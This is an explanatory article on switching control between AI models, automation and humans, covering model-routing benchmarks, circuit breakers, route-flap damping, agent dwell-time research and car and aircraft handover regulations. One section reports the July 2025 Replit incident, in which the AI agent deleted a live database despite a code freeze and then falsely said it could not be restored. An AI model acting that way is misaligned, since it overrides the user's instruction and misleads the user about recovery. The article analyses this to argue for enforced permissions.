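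In one benchmark, each of three turns adds instructions, such as a required keyword or a maximum length, and the final answer succeeds only if it meets all of them. Some of the changes in the success rate were:

| Model for the early turns | Model for the last turn | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | +5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | −4.5 |
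| GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.6 |

Of the 72 switches between different models, 18 had a statistically significant effect at the 95% level; about four would be expected by chance. The drop after switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant, but a router makes this kind of switch when a conversation becomes harder. Moving up to a stronger model may therefore bring less benefit than the models' separate scores suggest.

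The second benchmark asks a series of questions about a passage that stays in the conversation throughout. Sixteen of the 72 switches still had significant effects. The researchers suggest that the incoming model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled instead of rechecking the passage. This resembles bumpless transfer, except that the incoming model may carry over the earlier model's mistakes.

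Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and replaying old conversations through a new model before using it as a fallback. They also suggest giving the incoming model a short handover instruction, but they did not test one. Programs scored the answers, so the scores don't show whether a person would have noticed any difference.

### A code freeze that existed only in words

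Many programming agents have a planning mode, in which the agent reads files and proposes changes, and an acting mode, in which it makes them. Some also have intermediate settings that require the user's approval for each command. A label usually shows the current setting, but not what would stop the agent from violating it.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a programming platform. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, an instruction known as a "code freeze". According to Lemkin's posts, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

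Lemkin believed the system was in a frozen mode, but Replit's software had no such mode. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the database. In the state-diagram method for finding mode confusion, the user's diagram would contain a state that the machine's diagram lacked. A better display could have fixed this confusion only by showing Lemkin that the freeze was a request.

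The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour without access to what produced it. The agent's permissions are much easier to determine, and also easier to change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that development databases would be automatically separated from live ones. He also said the company was working on a mode for planning without changing the code.

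In an enforced freeze, the agent's database account could read data but not change it. The database would then reject any deletion the model attempted, much as a Simplex decision module blocks an unsafe command before it reaches the motors. The protection has to cover every route to the data, because an agent that can open a file containing an administrator's password could use the password to bypass the read-only account.

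Written instructions remain useful for rules that software can't easily check, such as "don't change the tone of this letter". But they only make an agent less likely to take an action, while permissions can make the action impossible. If an interface uses the same word, such as "locked", for both, users may rely too much on the instructions.

### Circuit breakers

Long before chat assistants, programmers had to stop services from switching badly when another service failed. A common tool is the circuit breaker, which Michael Nygard popularised in the book *Release It!* (2007). It sits between a program and a service that the program depends on, and has three states:

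| State | What happens to requests | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go to the service | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | They fail at once or go to a fallback | A timer moves the breaker to half-open |
| Half-open | A few go to the service as a test | Success closes the breaker, failure reopens it |

The names come from electrical circuits, in which current flows when the circuit is closed.

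Suppose an assistant sends 100 requests a second to a model that goes down for ten minutes. Without a circuit breaker, 60,000 requests would go to the failed model, and each user might wait for an error before getting a fallback. With a breaker that opens after five failures and then tests the model every 30 seconds, about 25 requests would go to the failed model and the rest would go straight to the fallback.

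The open state keeps the system on the fallback for a set time, and the half-open state then tests the model itself. Passing that test is better evidence for switching back than elapsed time alone. But if the model is still failing half of its requests, a single test has a 50% chance of closing the breaker too early. Requiring five successes in a row would cut this to about 3%.

A breaker also responds only to failures that software can count, such as errors or timeouts. When ChatGPT's router broke, users complained about weak answers. If those answers arrived on time and in the right format, an ordinary breaker would have counted them as successes.

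### Route-flap damping

A rule meant to prevent unstable switching can be too strict, as happened with internet routing. Networks on the internet announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. A route "flaps" when a network repeatedly withdraws and re-announces it, and each change can spread to routers around the world. In the 1990s, engineers introduced route-flap damping, which makes a router ignore a route that changes too often.

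The router keeps a penalty score for each route. With the long-standing default settings on Cisco routers, each withdrawal adds 1,000 points, and the score halves every 15 minutes. The router suppresses the route when the score passes 2,000 and uses it again when the score falls below 750. Three withdrawals in quick succession bring the score to nearly 3,000. The score then takes two halvings, or about 30 minutes, to reach 750, even if the route has worked perfectly since then.

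This method combines hysteresis with a memory of past changes. A route with occasional trouble avoids suppression because its penalty fades, while a persistently unstable one stays suppressed. The method's weakness is that the router counts the changes reported to it, which can greatly outnumber the real failures.

*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that a single withdrawal followed by a re-announcement could suppress a working route for up to an hour. When a route disappears, routers try one alternative path after another before they settle, and a distant router counts the resulting burst of updates as several flaps. Well-connected networks were especially vulnerable because they had more alternative paths to try.

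Later measurements by Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in its 2014 guidance, put numbers on the trade-off:

| Suppress threshold | Share of address blocks suppressed | Reduction in update messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 13% | About 47% |
| 6,000 | About 1.3% | About 19% |

Tripling the threshold spared nine tenths of the suppressed address blocks and kept two fifths of the reduction in traffic, because a few very unstable blocks caused much of the traffic. By 2006, the European network operators' group RIPE had advised members to turn damping off. The 2014 guidance recommended using it again with a threshold of at least 6,000.

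An AI service that penalised a model for each fallback could repeat the mistake. If a program retried five times during one brief outage, the service might record five failures and keep excluding the model long after the outage ended. Counting the five failures as one event would avoid this.

### Dwell time and hysteresis for AI agents

In 2026, several researchers proposed applying such rules to AI agents. The simplest proposal, in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), is that an agent reverses a decision only if this improves its objective by at least a set threshold. For eight regimes and a 10% threshold, the model gives an average dwell time of about 12 seconds, based on Hespanha and Morse's theorem. If the model uses their formula in the form given earlier, an observation must still have half its weight after nearly 12 minutes. An agent with such a long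 memory would react slowly when its user changed the subject.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an AI agent that chooses among controllers for a physical machine while also adjusting their settings. They proved that the machine settles if the average time between switches exceeds

ln ν/(γ − *Lρ*)

Without *Lρ*, this is the earlier condition for average dwell time, with ν as the disruption caused by a switch and γ as the rate of recovery. The agent adjusts the settings at a rate of at most ρ, and *L* measures how much this disturbs the machine. An agent that learns faster must switch less often. If *Lρ* reaches γ, the theorem gives no safe dwell time.

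Delays reduce the margin in the same way. Eslami and Yu define a "stability budget", with a total of γ to cover learning, delay and switching. In their example, γ is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2, so the minimum average time between switches is 1.30 seconds without learning or delay. It rises to 1.90 seconds with the learning rate and 0.03-second delay of their stable test case. A delay of 0.24 seconds would use up the whole budget. Language models often take longer than that to answer, so an agent that relied on one for each decision would have no stability guarantee with these numbers.

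Someone has to track the total for the whole system, because separate agents can together exceed the budget even when each stays within it. If one agent's learning uses 0.3 and another's switching uses 0.4, each is below the limit of 0.609, but their total of 0.7 is above it.

The researchers tested the theory on small simulated machines, without a language model. With no delay, the system became unstable when the dwell time fell below roughly 1.2 to 1.35 seconds, close to the predicted 1.30. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they took γ from one controller's matrix, which leaves out a feedback term present in the simulated machine. With that term included and no delay, the state's slowest decay rate drops from 0.61 to about 0.10, which is too slow for the 1.30-second guarantee to apply.

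Their test of the full budget compares one stable run with one unstable run. In the unstable run, learning alone uses 2.8, more than four times the budget, so the run is weak evidence about systems near the limit. The analysis also leaves out errors in interpreting language, which could make an agent switch for the wrong reason. It requires a machine with a measurable state and a target, which an ordinary conversation doesn't have.

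Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, need no such equations. Their system for long research tasks can "promote" part of a task by giving it a specialised agent, and later "demote" it to general handling. It estimates how much the specialised agent is worth, promotes above one threshold and demotes below a lower one. They proved that if the gap between thresholds is *g*, each estimate is wrong by at most η, and the true value changes by at most ρ per step, opposite switches are at least

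(*g* − 2η)/ρ

steps apart. For example, with thresholds of 10 and 2, errors of up to 2 and changes of up to 1 per step, the gap of 8 shrinks to 4, and at least four steps must pass. Sensor noise narrowed the drone's band in the same way. With a single threshold, they showed that estimation errors could cause a switch at every step even if the true value never changed.

Widening the gap between thresholds delays the switch when the task really does change. If keeping the old arrangement adds a loss of 5 units per step and the system takes 20 steps to drop it, the delay adds a loss of 100 units. Wong and colleagues tested their rule for deciding when to promote on 30,000 subtasks. It promoted wrongly in 0.04% of cases, compared with 14.9% for a rule based on complexity alone. The experiment didn't test whether separate thresholds reduced switching back and forth.

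No one has tested how these proposals affect users' mode awareness. Hysteresis could help by making switches less frequent, but it would also make the choice of model depend on earlier messages. A moderately hard question might go to a slow model after a difficult exchange and to a fast model after an easy one. Researchers could test hysteresis by giving two groups the same conversations, using one switching threshold for the first group and two for the second, and asking participants after each answer which model they thought had written it.

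## What regulations require when control changes hands

A carmaker that wants to sell a level 3 car in Europe or Japan must first show an approval authority how the car will hand over control, whereas OpenAI can change how ChatGPT switches between models without asking anyone for approval. The main rule for cars is UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

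*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The original version covered speeds only up to 60 km/h.

### Switching the system on

The system is off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver can activate it. The driver must also be wearing a seat belt and be available to take over, the road and weather must be suitable, and the recorder must be working. As with Drive Pilot, requiring a deliberate action keeps control from passing back and forth automatically. Formal models and accident investigations also support this requirement, because they often traced confusion to indirect mode changes.

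While the system is active, the car must show a steering wheel or vehicle symbol marked "A" or "AUTO". It must also have an indication in the driver's peripheral vision, such as a light on the steering wheel rim. Experiments support using a peripheral signal, because pilots looked at the mode display much less than at speed and altitude. But the instructor pilots in Sarter's study still missed many mode changes when a strip of coloured light signalled them.

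The car removes the "active" symbol to show that the system is off. This is a weak cue, like the vanishing indicator in the Boeing 737 experiment. To compensate, the regulation also requires a sound, unless the driver was responding to a takeover request that already included one.

The car must also keep checking that the driver can take over. It needs at least two signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a conscious head movement. Without them, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

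A driver who falls asleep could therefore pass as available for 30 seconds, ignore a warning for 15 and ignore a takeover request for 10 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover almost 2 km in those 55 seconds. The limits are a compromise, because a stricter test would catch sleeping drivers sooner but also disturb people who are sitting still watching a film. Manufacturers must provide documented evidence to justify the intervals they choose.

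### A takeover request that nobody answers

Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h and the driver does not respond to a takeover request:

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows the request, adds a sound or vibration, and stops films and games on its built-in screens | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent, including a vibration or jolt | 144 m |
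| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| 19 seconds | Comes to a halt, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

Experiments support the requirement for a sound or vibration, because drivers respond more slowly to purely visual requests. The four-second limit is harder to derive from evidence. Since the average takeover took 2.72 seconds, many drivers will have responded within four seconds, and the others will have at least six seconds left.

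Stopping the film on the car's screen removes one distraction, but it doesn't help a driver who is watching on a phone. Holding a device slows the takeover, yet the regulation leaves drivers' phone use to traffic law.

The car may not withdraw a takeover request, which ends only when the driver takes over or the minimal risk manoeuvre starts. This avoids the confusion that a cancelled request could cause, but it means every false alarm interrupts the driver.

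### Are ten seconds enough?

The car must wait at least ten seconds before starting its minimal risk manoeuvre. It has to keep driving until then, though it may slow down. After a severe failure it may start the manoeuvre at once, so the driver might get no grace period.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h with braking at 4 m/s², it must issue the request at least 524 m before the exit.

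The car can't give that much notice of a stationary vehicle it has only just detected. At 130 km/h, its sensors must have a range of at least 150 m, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds. A distracted driver might not respond in time, so the fallback is the car's own braking, and the regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 m, which leaves the car about half a second to react.

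Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but some drivers take longer. The slowest group in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged almost 20 seconds, and Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds at 70 mph. If that driver's car had started braking at 4 m/s² after ten seconds, it would have stopped nearly eight seconds before the driver took over. A more insistent warning would probably have made the driver respond faster.

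A takeover period longer than ten seconds would give slow drivers more time, but the car would have to keep driving longer in conditions it may be unable to handle. A shorter one would cause more unnecessary stops in traffic. No experiment identifies ten seconds as the best balance, so the number is better seen as a reasonable compromise than as a measured limit of human ability.

The time limit also applies to starting to drive, and driving steadily takes longer. In Merat and colleagues' simulator study, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds for their steering to settle. The regulation allows, but does not require, the car to help after the handover by gradually reducing its steering support.

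When regulators raised the speed limit for automated driving from 60 to 130 km/h, they didn't change the ten seconds a driver has to take over. They did require any car that drives itself faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. This makes sense because stopping in a lane is more dangerous in faster traffic, and a driver who is reading won't necessarily look up any sooner. A car that cannot reach a safer place is still allowed to stop in its own lane, where other vehicles could hit it, as happened to the two stationary Teslas.

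### Recognising that the driver has taken over

A driver can switch the system off by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. A steering movement must exceed a certain force and duration to count as an override. The threshold depends partly on whether the driver is attentive, which the car may determine from the direction of the driver's gaze or head.

A driver responding to a takeover request only has to take hold of the wheel, if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. This is a better test than the button press that some experiments accept as a takeover. But a driver who is looking at the road may still not have checked the next lane, as in Gold and colleagues' experiment.

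If the driver presses a pedal without holding the wheel, the car issues a takeover request and keeps steering. This protects against accidental switch-offs like those in the Gothenburg study. The regulation also requires protection against accidental use of the off switch, for example by making the driver press it twice.

The right amount of steering force for a driver to take control is uncertain, because the Miami and Nagoya crashes showed that requiring too little or too much can be dangerous. Each manufacturer sets its own threshold and has to justify it, so the same steering movement may have a different effect when a driver changes brands.

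The introduction to Regulation 157 states that the driver can always override the system, but a later clause allows the car to reduce or suppress the driver's input if that input would cause an imminent collision. This could prevent a crash when a startled driver swerves towards another car. It could also make a driver think that the steering has failed, as the helmsman of the John S. McCain did.

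### The recorder

The car must record every activation, takeover request, override and minimal risk manoeuvre, with its time and cause where relevant. The data must survive a serious crash and remain readable if the car loses power. The best argument for this requirement is that information is missing about the San Antonio crash and the two stationary Teslas.

The recorder stores times to the nearest second, with an accuracy of one second either way. Investigators can use this to establish the order of events, but it is too coarse to measure a takeover that lasts two or three seconds. The record also can't show what the driver believed.

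### When the driver stays responsible

UN Regulation 171, which covers level 2 systems, has been in force since 22 September 2024, according to the EU's legal database EUR-Lex. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions concerning the approval* (2024) says that the driver always remains responsible and must constantly monitor the road.

Regulation 157 requires the car to check whether the driver could take over, whereas Regulation 171 requires it to check whether the driver is already supervising. Under Regulation 171, the car monitors the driver's hands and eyes. It first asks the driver to hold the wheel or look at the road, then warns the driver to take control, and stops if the driver still does not respond. The driver can override the system at any time. Regulation 171 has no equivalent of the ten seconds for which a level 3 car must keep driving, because the driver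 should be ready to act immediately.

The surveys and films of everyday driving show why drivers need to be monitored. Cameras can detect when a driver is looking at a phone, but not when a driver is daydreaming.

Regulators are still adjusting these rules. *UN R171* (2026), from the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a March 2026 draft that would change how cars detect that a driver has stopped paying attention, and when they may hold off asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads. Hands-free driving may have a drawback, since Super Cruise drivers with no hands on the wheel were slower to start steering after the system dropped out.

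### The newer UN and Chinese rules

In early December 2026, four newer sets of rules had passed but had yet to take effect:

| Rules | What they cover | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| UN global technical regulation | Automated driving systems | Countries decide how to adopt it |
| China's GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
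| China's GB 44721-2026 | Levels 3 and 4 | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |

The UN forum adopted its rules on 24 June, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that they do not cover assisted driving. The global technical regulation has no automatic legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process to adopt some or all of it, or gives notice explaining why it can't.

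The new UN rules depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring of cars in use and on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. Monitoring could reveal the rare drivers who respond very late, whom an experiment with 30 people will probably miss. But much of the evidence will come from manufacturers, so its value depends on how closely authorities check it. Guidance for applying the rules is still in preparation, with a vote expected in March 2027.

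China's level 2 standard will affect many drivers. The Beijing News' *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had a level 2 system. Xu (2026) explains in *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* that drivers must read the instructions and complete training before using the system. While using it, they must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The car prompts them if they don't, and can warn them to take control immediately.

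The surveys support the training requirement, since most Tesla owners did not know that steering switched off their lane centring. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, because even experienced airline pilots had gaps in their knowledge of modes they rarely used.

China's standard specifies how level 3 and 4 cars must signal that the system is ready, active or switching off, according to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). A "ready" signal could prevent some of the failed attempts to start level 3 that researchers saw in Gothenburg. Under Regulation 157, the car does not have to show that the system is unavailable until the driver tries to activate it.

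The Chinese standard is also stricter about where a level 3 car stops. GlobalAutoRegs reports that every such car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre and must aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe.

### Aircraft

Authorities certify the cockpits of new airliner designs under rule 25.1302, which Europe adopted in 2007 and the United States in 2013. It requires manufacturers to give pilots clear, unambiguous information and to let them see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. The equipment must behave predictably, allow pilots to intervene, and help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

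A companion rule, 25.1329, requires the autopilot display to show the current mode, any armed modes and any transitions between modes. It also prohibits the autopilot from creating a hazard when a pilot pushes against it, as happened at Nagoya.

Accident investigations and simulator studies both support these requirements. The rule on behaviour is particularly valuable because a correct display is sometimes not enough, as happened on Asiana Flight 214.

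Rule 25.1302 sets no numerical limit, such as the share of mode changes that pilots may miss. Manufacturers have to persuade the authority that a design complies through analysis and trials with pilots. Degani and Heymann's test of interfaces could make the rule's term "predictable" more precise. The rule also assumes a qualified crew trained on the equipment, which car regulators can't assume.

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers run-time assurance for aircraft with software that engineers cannot fully verify. It describes much the same design as Simplex. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback (the "recovery function" in the standard) to the level that the aircraft's safety requires. The standard is voluntary unless an authority accepts it as a way of meeting its rules.

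Proofs and robot tests support this architecture, but designers still have to choose the switching thresholds for each aircraft. Jäger and colleagues' work with a robot showed that a threshold calculated from equations also needs testing on the real machine.

### Chat assistants

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Users must get this information no later than their first interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

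This helps when a company replaces a human employee with a bot, but it does little for mode awareness within an AI service. A user who sees a notice at the start of a conversation still won't know if a different model answers the tenth message. Jason Lemkin also would not have learned from such a notice that Replit's agent could still change the database during the code freeze. The complaints about ChatGPT's silent switches show that some users want to know which model is active, but nobody has measured how much a notice at every switch would help them.

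### Repeated drop-outs and several modes in one car

Regulation 157 does not limit how often a system may drop out, or set a minimum time before the driver may reactivate it. The closest it comes to a rule on stability is that the system may not deactivate or "unreasonably switch the control strategy" when there is a risk of collision. The regulation gives no number for what is unreasonable.

After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start. This lock never applies if the driver responds to every takeover request. China's level 3 rules have a similar lock. The lock delays the switch back to automation, in line with the recommendation from the Simplex tests, but it requires an action rather than a dwell time. A driver who restarts the engine at once may therefore be able to reactivate the system within seconds.

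A car could therefore hand control back to the driver every two minutes and still comply, as long as each request met the rules. The driver might spend a third of each cycle readjusting to steering. The recorder stores these events, so regulators could count them, but a note in Regulation 157 mentions a possible capacity of 2,500 entries, intended to cover six months. If each cycle produced three entries, for activation, request and deactivation, a car that handed back control every two minutes would fill the recorder in about 28 hours of automated driving and then start overwriting the oldest data.

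When a driver switches off a level 3 system, Regulation 157 does not allow the car to change automatically to a level 2 system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Emergency braking and similar safety functions stay on. A handover therefore always means that the driver has to do all the driving. But a driver who was using level 2 beforehand may expect to return to it, as two of the confused drivers in Gothenburg did.

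GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a German and British proposal from December 2025 to let automated driving fall back to assisted driving. This would make the handover less abrupt, but drivers would have to recognise that they were now responsible for watching the road even though the car was still steering.

Regulation 157's display rules do not mention cars that also have a level 2 mode, although BMW sold cars with both level 2 and level 3 modes. If an authority wanted carmakers to prove that drivers can tell the two modes apart, it would have to decide how to measure this, since Plum and Shi know of no standard test of mode awareness in driving.
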